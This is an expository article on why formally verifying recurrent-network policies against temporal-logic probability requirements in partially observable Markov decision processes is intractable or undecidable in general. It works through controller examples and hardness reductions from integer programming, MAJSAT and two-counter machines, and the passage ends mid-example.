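# Why verifying a recurrent-network policy against temporal logic in a partially observable environment is intractable in general

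## The verification problem and the terms it uses

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. For an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment, the requirement usually concerns whole runs ("never collide", "reach the goal") and includes a probability, because chance affects what happens. Many agents also see only part of their environment, so the right action can depend on something they saw many steps ago. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) suit such agents because they carry a vector of numbers from one step to the next. This vector can hold information about the past, but that memory also makes the agent's behaviour hard to verify.

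Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a typical case. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a square grid that contains fixed obstacles and one obstacle that moves at random. The agent observes only which of eight nearby positions contain an obstacle, and it must reach a goal cell without hitting anything. Suppose an RNN chooses the moves, and someone must prove that the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.95. Simulated runs can make this plausible, but a proof has to cover every path the moving obstacle can take and every response of the network to what the agent then observes.

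Verification here means deciding whether a given policy, the rule that selects actions, meets the requirement. Synthesis means deciding whether any policy meets the requirement and producing one if so. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) call verifying RNN policies against such requirements "in general, hard". How hard it is, and why, depends on details that everyday descriptions of the problem leave open, so the terms need exact definitions.

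### The environment and the policy

The standard model of the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of

- a finite set $S$ of environment states, with a probability distribution over the state in which a run starts;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T$, which gives for each state $s$ and action $a$ a probability distribution $T(s,a)$ over the next state;
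- a finite set $Z$ of observations and a function $O$ that assigns an observation $O(s)$ to each state.

On a ten-by-ten grid with one moving obstacle, an environment state consists of the agent's cell and the obstacle's cell, so there are 10,000 states. Eight yes/no readings allow at most 256 observations, and many states therefore look alike to the agent. In a more extreme example, *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) describes a robot that observes only whether its cell is gray, white or blue. A sensor that sometimes errs also fits the definition, because one can move its randomness into the environment state, though this makes the model polynomially larger.

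The verifier has the whole model, including the transition probabilities. A proof therefore applies to the model, and it applies to a physical robot only as far as the model is accurate.

During a run, the agent receives an observation $z_0$, takes an action $a_0$, receives $z_1$, and so on. The observation sequence up to step $t$ is $z_0 a_0 z_1 a_1 \dots z_t$; it includes the actions because they are also available to the agent. A belief is the probability of each environment state given this sequence, and it can be computed using the model. A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every observation sequence. Two runs with the same observation sequence must therefore lead to the same distribution, even if their environment states differ.

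The number of possible observation sequences has no upper limit, so nobody can write a policy down as a table that covers them all. A recurrent policy replaces the table with two functions. An update function $f$ computes a new hidden state from the old one, the last action and the new observation, and an action function $g$ turns the hidden state into a distribution over actions:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, z_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim g(h_{t+1}).$$

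The hidden state $h_t$ is a vector of real numbers. Carr and colleagues use a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer for $f$, a common recurrent design with a built-in mechanism for keeping and discarding information. Their $g$ ends in a softmax layer, which converts scores into probabilities.

A finite-state controller has the same two parts but a much simpler memory. It has a finite set $N$ of $k$ memory nodes and starts in one of them. Its action function $\alpha(n,z)$ gives a distribution over actions for each node $n$ and observation $z$, and its update function $\delta(n,z,a)$ gives the next node, possibly at random, after action $a$. A controller with a single node is memoryless, because its distribution over actions depends only on the current observation. The two kinds of policy differ formally in that a controller's memory takes one of $k$ values, while a network's hidden state ranges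 over a continuum. Some current methods derive one kind of policy from the other. Tappler, Kurečka and colleagues (2026), for instance, train a recurrent policy and then construct a finite-state controller that mimics it.

### From a policy to a probability

Once a policy fixes how the agent chooses, no free choices remain in the POMDP. What is left is a purely random process, the induced Markov chain. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, define it over whole histories. Its states are the finite paths $\rho$ of the environment, and the probability of extending $\rho$, which ends in state $s$, by the action $a$ and the next state $s'$ is

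$$\sigma(\rho)(a)\cdot T(s,a)(s'),$$

where $\sigma(\rho)$ is the distribution that the policy assigns to the observation sequence of $\rho$. This definition works for every policy, but the chain has infinitely many states, because paths can be arbitrarily long.

For a finite-state controller a much smaller chain describes the same behaviour. The future depends only on the current environment state and the current memory node, so the pairs $(s,n)$ can serve as the states, and the probability of moving from $(s,n)$ to $(s',n')$ is

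$$\sum_{a \in A} \alpha(n,O(s))(a)\cdot T(s,a)(s')\cdot \delta(n,O(s),a)(n').$$

*Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) points out that a finite POMDP and a finite-state controller always give a finite Markov chain. The same construction works for a recurrent policy, using pairs $(s,h)$ of POMDP state and hidden state, but $h$ can take a new value at every step, in which case the set of reachable pairs is infinite. Most of the theory that follows depends on this difference.

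Requirements on runs need a language of their own. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from basic statements that are true or false in each environment state, such as "crash" or "goal", and combines them with "and", "not" and operators that refer to time:

- $\bigcirc\psi$ holds if $\psi$ holds from the next step on;
- $\Box\psi$ holds if $\psi$ holds from every step on ("always");
- $\psi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi_2$ holds if $\psi_2$ holds at some step and $\psi_1$ at every step before it ("until");
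- $\Diamond\psi$ holds if $\psi$ holds from some step on ("eventually").

The grid task is $\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal}$, which means that the agent must reach the goal without crashing first. Operators can be nested, so $\Box\Diamond A$ means that the run visits $A$ infinitely often. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. A threshold requirement adds a probability bound to the formula. For example, $P_{\geq 0.95}(\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal})$ holds for a policy if runs of the induced Markov chain satisfy the formula with probability at least 0.95. The bound can also be an upper bound, as in $P_{\leq 0.1}(\Diamond\,\text{crit})$, which requires the probability of ever entering a critical state to be at most 10%.

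### A five-state example

Carr and colleagues illustrate the role of memory with a five-state POMDP. A run starts in $s_0$, $s_1$ or $s_2$, each with probability 1/3. All three produce the observation "blue", so the agent cannot tell them apart. In each, it can go up or down. The states $s_3$ and $s_4$ each have their own observation, and a run that enters one of them stays there. The requirement, $P_{\geq 0.9}(\Diamond s_3)$, is to reach $s_3$ with probability at least 0.9.

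The following transitions are one way, though not the only way, to obtain the results that they report.

| From | Up leads to | Down leads to |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_4$ |
| $s_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_3$ |
| $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |

Suppose a controller has one memory node and always goes up. From $s_2$ it reaches the target immediately. From $s_0$ it moves to $s_1$, which it never leaves. It therefore succeeds from only one of three equally likely starting states, so its success probability is 1/3, as the paper reports. A controller that always goes down also has a success probability of 1/3, because it succeeds only from $s_1$.

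A controller with two memory nodes succeeds with probability 1. In node 0 it goes up and switches to node 1; in node 1 it goes down and switches back. A run from $s_2$ reaches $s_3$ on the first move. A run from $s_0$ or $s_1$ is in $s_1$ after the first move, and going down then leads to $s_3$. The observation at the second step is still "blue", from which the agent learns only that it did not start in $s_2$. The second node records that the agent has already gone up once.

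The figure of 1/3 is for the controller that always goes up, so it does not rule out every one-node controller. A one-node controller can also choose at random, going up with probability $p$ and down with probability $1-p$. Checking whether this helps is itself a small verification problem.

### How to verify a finite-state controller

Write $x_i$ for the probability of reaching $s_3$ from $s_i$ under the coin-flipping controller. With the transitions in the table,

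$$x_0 = p\,x_1,\qquad x_1 = p\,x_1 + (1-p),\qquad x_2 = p.$$

For any $p$ below 1, the middle equation gives $x_1 = 1$, because an agent that keeps flipping the coin in $s_1$ will eventually go down. Then $x_0 = p$, and the overall success probability is $(1+2p)/3$. At $p = 0.9$ this is about 0.93, so a one-node controller meets the requirement if it randomises. This fits a remark by Carr and colleagues (2019) that randomisation can often replace memory. It does not fully replace memory here, because no value of $p$ brings the probability to 1, which the two-node controller achieves.

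At $p = 1$ the middle equation becomes $x_1 = x_1$, which has infinitely many solutions. A model checker, a program that decides whether a model satisfies a formula, avoids this by first searching the transition graph for states that cannot reach the target and setting their probabilities to 0. Here those states are $s_0$ and $s_1$, and the answer is again 1/3.

The general procedure first translates the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads a run step by step and records in its state how far the run has progressed with respect to the formula. For $\neg\text{crash}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{goal}$, three states are enough: undecided, succeeded and failed. For formulas about endless repetition, the automaton has pairs $(L_i, K_i)$ of sets of its states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $L_i$ infinitely often and $K_i$ only finitely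 often.

The second step forms the product. Each of its states is a triple of environment state, memory node and automaton state, and all three components move together. The product is again a finite Markov chain, and every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it cannot leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. The automaton's acceptance condition therefore has the same outcome for almost every run that enters a given set of this kind, and the model checker can label each set as accepting or not. What remains is the probability of reaching an accepting set. It comes from linear equations of the form

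$$x_v = \sum_w P(v,w)\,x_w,$$

with one unknown for each state $v$ of the product, the value 1 in accepting sets and the value 0 wherever no accepting set is reachable. Comparing the solution at the start of the run with the threshold gives the verdict. Planning research evaluates controllers in much the same way: *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) obtains a controller's expected reward from a linear system with one equation for each pair of memory node and environment state.

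For the ten-by-ten grid, a controller with eight nodes and the three-state automaton give only 240,000 unknowns. Each equation involves just the few states that the chain can reach in one step, and the time to solve the system grows polynomially with its size. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm routinely solve such systems, and Carr and colleagues say these methods can handle Markov chains with billions of states.

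However, the computation required depends on the size of the product, which can be large even when the description is short. Each additional moving obstacle multiplies the number of environment states on this grid by 100, so six obstacles give $10^{14}$ states. The automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the formula in the worst case, although good translation tools usually keep it far smaller. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system, which makes exact verification infeasible for high-dimensional environments. The procedure also requires the product to be finite. The 2019 paper's statement that one can check a candidate policy in polynomial time is correct for the finite-memory policies that its method extracts, but it does not cover arbitrary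 recurrent policies, for which there may be infinitely many unknowns.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies yes/no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the written description of the POMDP, policy, formula and threshold. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size, and computer scientists roughly equate this with tractability. Five other concepts matter for recurrent policies.

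NP contains the problems in which every "yes" instance has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether some deterministic two-node controller reaches a target with probability at least 0.9 in a given POMDP. The certificate is such a controller, and a computer can check it by solving linear equations for its probability of reaching the target.

PP contains the problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of possible computations end in "yes". Threshold requirements lead to this class because comparing a probability over exponentially many runs with a bound is a similar counting problem.

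PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. It includes NP and PP, since a machine can check every possibility one at a time and reuse the same memory.

EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time $2^{q(n)}$ for some polynomial $q$, where $n$ is the input size. The hardest problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The same is widely believed, but not proved, for the hardest problems in NP, PP and PSPACE.

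An undecidable problem is outside all of these, because every algorithm for it runs forever or gives a wrong answer on some input. Faster machines and more memory don't change this.

A problem is hard for a class if an efficient translation turns every problem in the class into an instance of it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Both terms describe the worst case over all instances, so they do not imply that a particular instance is difficult. The five-state example is an instance of a synthesis problem that is undecidable in general, yet a few lines of reasoning settle it. No single instance can be undecidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. Carr and colleagues also report policies that provably meet their requirements in POMDPs with up to millions of states. A hardness theorem rules out a fast procedure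 that works for all inputs, but not procedures that work on many of the inputs people care about. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm is of little use on a grid with $10^{14}$ states.

### Three published claims

Carr and colleagues make three statements about the limits of the field. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, who include Carr and Topcu, repeat them almost unchanged.

The first statement is about sequences of a fixed length. One can analyse an RNN formally by unrolling it for a chosen number of steps, which means writing it as a feedforward network with one layer for each step. They write that checking the agent's behaviour against the requirement for all possible sequences of that length in the POMDP is intractable. This is a claim about verification, because the policy is given.

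They also make two claims about synthesis. Citing Madani and colleagues (1999), they state that computing policies that satisfy temporal logic requirements is undecidable for POMDPs. For their own task of finding a finite-memory policy that meets a threshold requirement, they conclude that "each method is necessarily incomplete", meaning that it will miss a suitable policy in some POMDPs that have one.

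The distinction matters because verification can be tractable even when synthesis is hard. For example, finding a finite-state controller that meets a threshold requirement is undecidable when the number of nodes is unbounded, but checking a given controller requires solving a system of linear equations. The undecidability of synthesis therefore cannot explain why a given recurrent policy is hard to verify.

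The claim about fixed-length sequences needs separate support, and the paper gives little. It cites a 1999 article by Meuleau and colleagues on searching for good finite-state controllers, which is another synthesis problem. The number of sequences does not prove intractability either. With 256 possible observations, there are up to $256^{20}$, or about $10^{48}$, sequences of length twenty, but the equations for a finite-state controller cover infinitely many runs at once. A proof that verification is intractable must show that no comparable shortcut exists for recurrent policies.

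## Checking every observation sequence of a fixed length

With 256 possible observations per step, ten steps on the grid allow up to $256^{10} = 2^{80}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, observation sequences, not counting the actions in between. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 38 million years.

Most of these sequences cannot occur in the environment. Suppose the starting positions are known, the policy is deterministic and the moving obstacle has five possible moves. Each step then branches in at most five ways, so ten moves produce at most $5^{10}$ sequences, about 9.8 million, which a computer can list. But the bound still grows exponentially and reaches about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ at 34 moves, so leaving out impossible sequences only increases the length at which listing the rest becomes infeasible.

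### Why histories merge in a controller

For a finite-state controller, the verifier never needs to list sequences. It keeps a table with one entry $p_t(s,n)$ for each pair of environment state and memory node, which holds the probability of being in that pair after $t$ steps. One pass over the table gives the next one:

$$p_{t+1}(s',n') = \sum_{s,n} p_t(s,n)\cdot P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big),$$

where $P$ is the transition probability of the induced Markov chain. Two histories that end in the same pair have the same future, so the verifier can add their probabilities and forget how they differed. A ten-step check updates the table ten times. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, run a similar recursion backwards from the goal states. They use it to show that evaluating a plan is easy when its description lists every plan step and the description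 of the environment lists every state.

With a recurrent policy, histories merge only if they leave exactly the same hidden state. A single number can prevent this. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use the update

$$h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is 0 or 1 and $h_0 = 0$. The inputs 1, 0, 1 produce the values 1, 0.25 and 1.0625, while 0, 0, 1 ends at exactly 1. In binary notation, each update moves the earlier digits two places to the right and writes the new bit in front, so $h_t$ contains the whole input sequence. With eight such numbers, one for each yes/no reading on the grid, $2^{80}$ observation sequences would lead to $2^{80}$ different hidden states.

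That alone does not make verification hard, because different hidden states can produce the same behaviour. If the action depends only on whether $h_t$ is at least 1, it depends only on the latest bit, so a memoryless controller can produce the same actions. A verification algorithm might exploit this, so a hardness proof has to rule out a fast method that works for every network.

### A theorem about state space models

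Alsmann and Lange prove a result of this kind for state space models, a class of recurrent network that researchers have developed as an alternative to the transformer for language modelling. Each layer of such a model updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = G(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + u(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $G(x_t)$ is a matrix and $u(x_t)$ is a vector. The update is linear in the old hidden state. A feedforward network then computes the layer's output from $h_t$ and $x_t$. It consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\mathrm{relu}(y) = \max(0,y)$ for a weighted sum $y$ of their inputs. The model accepts an input sequence if its final output is 1.

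Given a model and a number $n$, the problem is to decide whether the model accepts at least one sequence of length at most $n$. Its complexity depends on how $n$ is written. The number 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary but only ten digits in binary, so with unary the input is at least as long as the longest sequence to be checked. Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is NP-complete when $n$ is in unary.

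The problem is in NP because an accepted sequence serves as a certificate, and running the model on it once checks it in polynomial time. The length is written in unary, so the sequence is no longer than the input. The same argument works for a recurrent ReLU network with rational weights. Each step adds only a limited number of digits to the numbers in its hidden state, so they stay short enough for exact calculation.

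Safety is the opposite question, since a policy is safe if no sequence leads to an unsafe output. Alsmann and Lange give the example of a model that must reject every input containing certain suspicious symbols. Verifying the model means showing that it accepts no such input. This kind of problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" instances have short, checkable certificates. A single bad sequence proves that a policy is unsafe, and anyone can check it by replaying it. Nobody knows whether every safe policy has a comparably short proof of safety. If every one did, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

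### The reduction from integer programming

To prove hardness, Alsmann and Lange start from zero-one integer programming, which is NP-complete. An instance consists of a $d \times d$ matrix $A$ of natural numbers and a vector $b$. The question is whether some vector $v$ of zeros and ones satisfies $Av = b$, which means that some of the columns of $A$ add up to $b$.

Their model reads a list of column numbers. On reading $i$, it adds column $i$ of $A$ to the first half of its hidden state and adds 1 to the $i$-th counter in the second half. With $e_i$ for the vector that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the update is

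$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} A \\ I \end{pmatrix} e_i,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. After each input, the output network tests whether the first half equals $b$ and every counter is at most 1.

ReLUs can carry out these tests exactly on whole numbers. For equality with a number $c$, two of them feed a third:

$$N_{=c}(x) = \mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x-(c-1)) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-c)\big).$$

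For $c = 5$, the inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7 give 0, 1, 0 and 0. The test for "at most $c$" is $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(c+1-x) - \mathrm{relu}(c-x))$. The network checks that all $2d$ tests succeed by testing whether their results sum to $2d$.

Take the instance

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 4 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row requires $v_1 + 4v_3 = 5$, so $v_1$ and $v_3$ must both be 1. The first row then reads $3 + 5v_2 + 2 = 5$, which leaves $v_2 = 0$. The only solution is $v = (1,0,1)$, and it also satisfies the third row, because $2 + 1 = 3$. The model finds the solution when it reads column numbers 1 and 3:

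| Input so far | Running total | Counters |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1, 3 | (5, 5, 3) | (1, 0, 1) |

After the second input, the total equals $b$ and no counter exceeds 1, so the model accepts. The only other sequence it accepts is 3, 1.

The counters prevent the model from using a column twice. If $b$ were $(6,2,4)$, the sequence 1, 1 would produce the right total, although no vector of zeros and ones solves the equations. The counters also limit the length of accepted sequences to $d$, since any longer sequence repeats a column.

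The translation from $A$ and $b$ to the model takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for checking all sequences of length $d$ would therefore solve every zero-one integer program, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time. Three columns are easy to check by hand, but with 80 columns there are $2^{80}$ vectors, as many as there are ten-step observation sequences on the grid.

An ordinary recurrent network of ReLUs can do the same. Its update applies a ReLU to each entry of the new hidden state:

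$$h_t = \mathrm{relu}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t).$$

Let $W$ be the identity matrix, let $U$ consist of $A$ stacked on $I$, and let $x_t$ be $e_i$. All entries of $A$ are natural numbers, so the running totals never become negative and the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The hidden states are exactly those in the table, and the output network can stay the same.

### From an accepted sequence to a crash

In this example, the policy acts in an environment with four states. The states $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ produce the observations 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth is a crash state with its own observation. A run starts in $q_1$, $q_2$ or $q_3$ with probability 1/3 each. The action "continue" leads to one of these three states, with probability 1/3 each. The action "unsafe" leads to the crash state, where the run stays.

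The policy is the ReLU network. It takes the action "unsafe" when the test succeeds and "continue" otherwise. The requirement is that a crash within three moves has probability 0:

$$P_{\leq 0}\big(\bigcirc\text{crash} \vee \bigcirc\bigcirc\text{crash} \vee \bigcirc\bigcirc\bigcirc\text{crash}\big).$$

The policy violates the requirement because a run crashes if its first two observations are 1, 3 or 3, 1, which happens with probability 2/9. For a general $d \times d$ matrix, the environment has $d+1$ states and the formula covers $d$ moves. The policy meets the requirement exactly when $Av = b$ has no solution, so verifying a ReLU recurrent policy over a bounded horizon is coNP-hard. Because of the counters, a run that has not crashed after $d$ moves never will, so verifying that the policy never crashes is also coNP-hard.

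This version assumes the policy always takes the action with the highest score. A softmax layer would give "unsafe" a small positive probability at every step, so the bound in the requirement could no longer be 0. The construction still works with softmax if the scores are far enough apart, because accidental crashes are then much less likely than even one sequence that passes the test, and a small positive bound separates the two cases.

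Every state in this environment has its own observation, so the hardness comes from the policy's memory and not from hidden state. A policy that always chooses "continue" would never crash and needs no memory. In general, when the agent can see the environment state and only has to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal. A neural network without memory would be easy to verify here, because the verifier could evaluate it once for each observation and treat the resulting table as a one-node controller.

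Partial observability gives the designer a reason to use memory. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) explain in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that an optimal policy for a POMDP may need the complete history to choose its next action. A recurrent network can store information from that history compactly, and the same compactness lets it encode an integer program.

### How large the hidden numbers must be

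The problem remains hard even when hidden states have a realistic number of digits. Alsmann and Lange observe that if $m$ is the largest entry of $A$, about $\log_2 d + \log_2 m$ bits are enough for each running total. With 80 columns and entries up to 1,000, that is 17 bits.

The problem is still hard even if every entry is 0 or 1. If $b$ is all ones, the problem is to select columns that together contain exactly one 1 in each row. This is the exact cover problem, which is also NP-complete. With 0 and 1 entries, no running total exceeds the number of inputs, so each total takes few values. But the hidden state contains many totals, and together they can take exponentially many combinations of values.

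By contrast, if the hidden state is a single running total of small integers, many observation histories lead to the same state. For example, if each of ten inputs adds an integer from 0 to 100, the total can take at most 1,001 values, and a verifier can treat these as the memory nodes of a finite-state controller. A single total is hard to check only if the numbers are large enough to produce exponentially many different sums. Whether the table method works therefore depends on the number of reachable hidden states, which cannot be determined from the number of hidden units alone.

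### Long horizons in short notation

When $n$ is written in binary, twenty digits can specify a horizon of about a million steps. An accepted sequence can then be exponentially longer than the input, so the guess-and-check argument shows only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" instances have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. As a lower bound, Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, in which the matrix $G(x_t)$ can depend on the input but has nonzero entries only on its diagonal.

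The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some finite run satisfies a given LTL formula, which is PSPACE-complete. For each formula, the proof constructs a model that reads a run backwards and accepts it if the run satisfies the formula. The model's hidden state keeps track of the formula's parts, such as $\psi_1$, $\psi_2$ and $\psi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi_2$.

Reading backwards turns questions about the future into questions about what the model has already read. The formula $\bigcirc\psi$ is true at a step if $\psi$ was true at the previous input, which the model can recover from a number of the form $\frac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$. The formula $\psi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi_2$ is true if $\psi_2$ is true now, or if $\psi_1$ is true now and the whole formula was true at the previous input. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this gives

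$$u_t = \min(1,\ \psi_{1,t}\cdot u_{t-1} + \psi_{2,t}).$$

If some finite run satisfies a formula of size $k$, then so does a run of at most $k \cdot 2^k$ steps. This bound is exponential in $k$, but writing it in binary takes only about $k + \log_2 k$ digits, so the translation stays polynomial.

The product $\psi_{1,t}\cdot u_{t-1}$ requires a matrix that depends on the input. For time-invariant models, whose matrix is the same at every step, Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness and leave open whether the problem is harder. A ReLU recurrent policy does not need such a matrix if its update function has several layers. Both factors are 0 or 1, so their product equals $\mathrm{relu}(\psi_{1,t} + u_{t-1} - 1)$, and the PSPACE lower bound applies to these policies too.

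### Why probabilities require counting

To show that the probability of a bad run is 0, the verifier only has to check that no bad run exists. For other thresholds, it has to calculate the total probability of all bad runs.

A slightly different environment makes the calculation simple. At each step $i$ from 1 to $n$, the environment produces a fair random bit $v_i$, and the agent observes both $i$ and $v_i$. The network adds column $i$ to its running total if the bit is 1. It no longer needs counters, because each column number comes up only once. After the last bit, the network takes the unsafe action if the total equals $b$ and a safe action otherwise. The environment has two states for each step, one per bit value, and two final states, crash and safe, so three columns give eight states.

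Each vector $v$ now corresponds to exactly one sequence of bits, and each sequence has probability $2^{-n}$. The probability of a crash is therefore

$$p = \frac{\#\{v \in \{0,1\}^n : Av = b\}}{2^n}.$$

In the worked example, only the bits 1, 0, 1 lead to a crash, so $p = 1/8$. In general, multiplying $p$ by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions. An algorithm that computes the exact probability of a violation can therefore count the solutions of any zero-one integer program. Such counting is one of the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems of counting an instance's certificates. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, because there is one exactly when the count is above 0.

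The corresponding yes/no problem, comparing $p$ with a threshold, is PP-hard for recurrent policies even over a bounded horizon. To show this, we replace the test $Av = b$ with a Boolean formula $\varphi$ in the variables $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The network stores the bits in its hidden state, and its output layers evaluate $\varphi$, computing "not $x$" as $1 - x$ and "$x$ and $y$" as $\mathrm{relu}(x+y-1)$. The network takes the unsafe action if $\varphi$ is true, so it crashes with probability above 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments make $\varphi$ true. Deciding whether they do is MAJSAT, which is PP-complete.

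The argument also works for thresholds other than 1/2. Suppose the environment starts the test with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. The crash probability then exceeds 0.05 exactly when more than half of the assignments make $\varphi$ true. A verifier that can always decide whether a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95, as in the grid task, can therefore solve MAJSAT.

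The problem also belongs to PP if the horizon is in unary, the network's output takes polynomial time to compute and all probabilities are multiples of $2^{-k}$ for some $k$ no larger than the input size. Replacing each transition of probability $c/2^k$ with $c$ branches of probability $1/2^k$ gives a tree whose full paths are all equally likely. Whether a given path ends in a crash can be checked in polynomial time. The requirement then depends on whether the share of crashing paths exceeds the threshold, and PP is defined by this kind of comparison. Exact threshold checking for these policies is therefore PP-complete.

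### The same difficulty in planning and budgeting

Littman and colleagues find the same complexity in a problem without neural networks: deciding whether a given plan reaches a goal with probability above a threshold. Each state in their environments consists of $n$ true/false variables, and a short set of rules specifies how actions change them. There are $2^n$ states, although the description may be only slightly longer than $n$. They prove that the problem is PP-complete in such environments when the plan has no loops.

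The proof also uses MAJSAT, and Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk give a shorter version of it in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*. The environment moves from its starting state to one of $2^n$ states, one for each assignment, chosen uniformly at random. It then moves to the goal if the assignment makes the formula true, and to a rejecting state otherwise. The plan takes the same action twice.

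In that proof, the plan is trivial and the environment has exponentially many states. With the recurrent policy, the environment has only $2n+2$ states, but the network's hidden state can take exponentially many values. In both cases, a short description defines a product Markov chain too large to write down. The following table compares the cases with a bounded horizon given in unary and a policy that either has no loops or has recurrent memory.

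| Environment | Policy's memory | Comparing a probability with a threshold | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state listed | Every node listed | Polynomial time | Littman and colleagues |
| Short rules | Every node listed | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Short rules | Short rules | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Every state listed | Hidden state of a ReLU network | PP-complete | The MAJSAT network |

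The complexity class stays the same when both descriptions are short. In that row, the plans' memory nodes consist of true/false variables, and decision trees specify how to move between nodes. These plans resemble a recurrent network whose hidden state consists of bits.

Accumulated costs produce the same difficulty. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) considers Markov chains in which each transition has a natural-number cost. For chains without cycles, deciding whether the total cost at the end meets given inequalities with at least a given probability is PP-complete. A recurrent policy with one hidden unit can keep such a total, so even a very small network can be hard to verify if the numbers it adds are large.

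These results concern exact comparisons with a threshold. Estimating the probability of a violation to within a few percentage points is much easier, because one can simulate runs instead of listing every sequence.

### What the usual citation proves

Carr and colleagues support their claim about fixed-length sequences by citing an article by Meuleau and colleagues. That article is about synthesis and has no theorem about recurrent networks or temporal logic. Meuleau and colleagues judge controllers by expected reward, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones.

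The main hardness result is that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard. The proof combines the environment and the memory nodes into a larger POMDP, in which the controller becomes a memoryless policy. Finding the best memoryless policy was already known to be NP-hard.

Evaluating a given controller, by contrast, requires only solving a system of linear equations. A search algorithm that evaluates its candidates this way found optimal four-node controllers for mazes with almost 1,000 states in less than six hours.

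One remark in the paper resembles the claim, but it is about computing an optimal policy rather than verifying a given one. Meuleau and colleagues call the standard calculation highly intractable, partly because it "considers every possible sequence of observations". That calculation has to choose an action for each sequence, whereas a verifier receives a policy with all choices already made, so the remark does not show that verification is hard.

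If "intractable" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP, the reductions from integer programming and MAJSAT show that the claim by Carr and colleagues is nevertheless correct for ReLU recurrent policies. Their own policies use LSTM layers, to which these reductions do not directly apply. An LSTM can keep an approximate running total, but its gates take values strictly between 0 and 1, so it loses a little of the old total at every step. Extending the proof to LSTMs would require showing that these errors stay small enough over the whole horizon for the final test to give the right answer.

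## Checking runs of any length, with exact numbers and with machine numbers

A requirement such as $\Box\neg\text{crash}$ ("never crash") covers runs of every length, so a policy that avoids crashing for a thousand steps may still violate it on the next. In the integer-programming example, the network's counters ruled out a crash after the first $d$ moves, so a verifier could stop there. Recurrent policies in general have no such limit. Whether an algorithm can verify them depends on how the network stores numbers. If the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm gives the right verdict on every policy. Such an algorithm does exist when every number is stored in a fixed number of bits, but it can take an impractically long time.

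### Machines with two counters

The proof for exact arithmetic starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for all programs, and the result also holds for very primitive programming languages. Alsmann and Lange use one of the most primitive, the Minsky machine. It has a finite set of control states and two counters, which hold natural numbers and start at 0. Each control state except the final one has an instruction of one of two kinds:

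- add 1 to a given counter and go to a given control state;
- look at a given counter, then subtract 1 and go to one control state if it is above 0, or go to another if it is 0.

The machine halts when it reaches its final state. Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can simulate any computer program by storing the program's whole memory as one large number in the first counter and using the second to do arithmetic on it. The simulation is extremely slow, but this doesn't affect whether the program stops.

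The machine below has four instructions.

| Control state | Instruction |
|---|---|
| $q_0$ | Add 1 to counter 1, go to $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | Add 1 to counter 1, go to $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | If counter 1 is above 0, subtract 1 and go to $q_3$; if it is 0, go to the final state $q_f$ |
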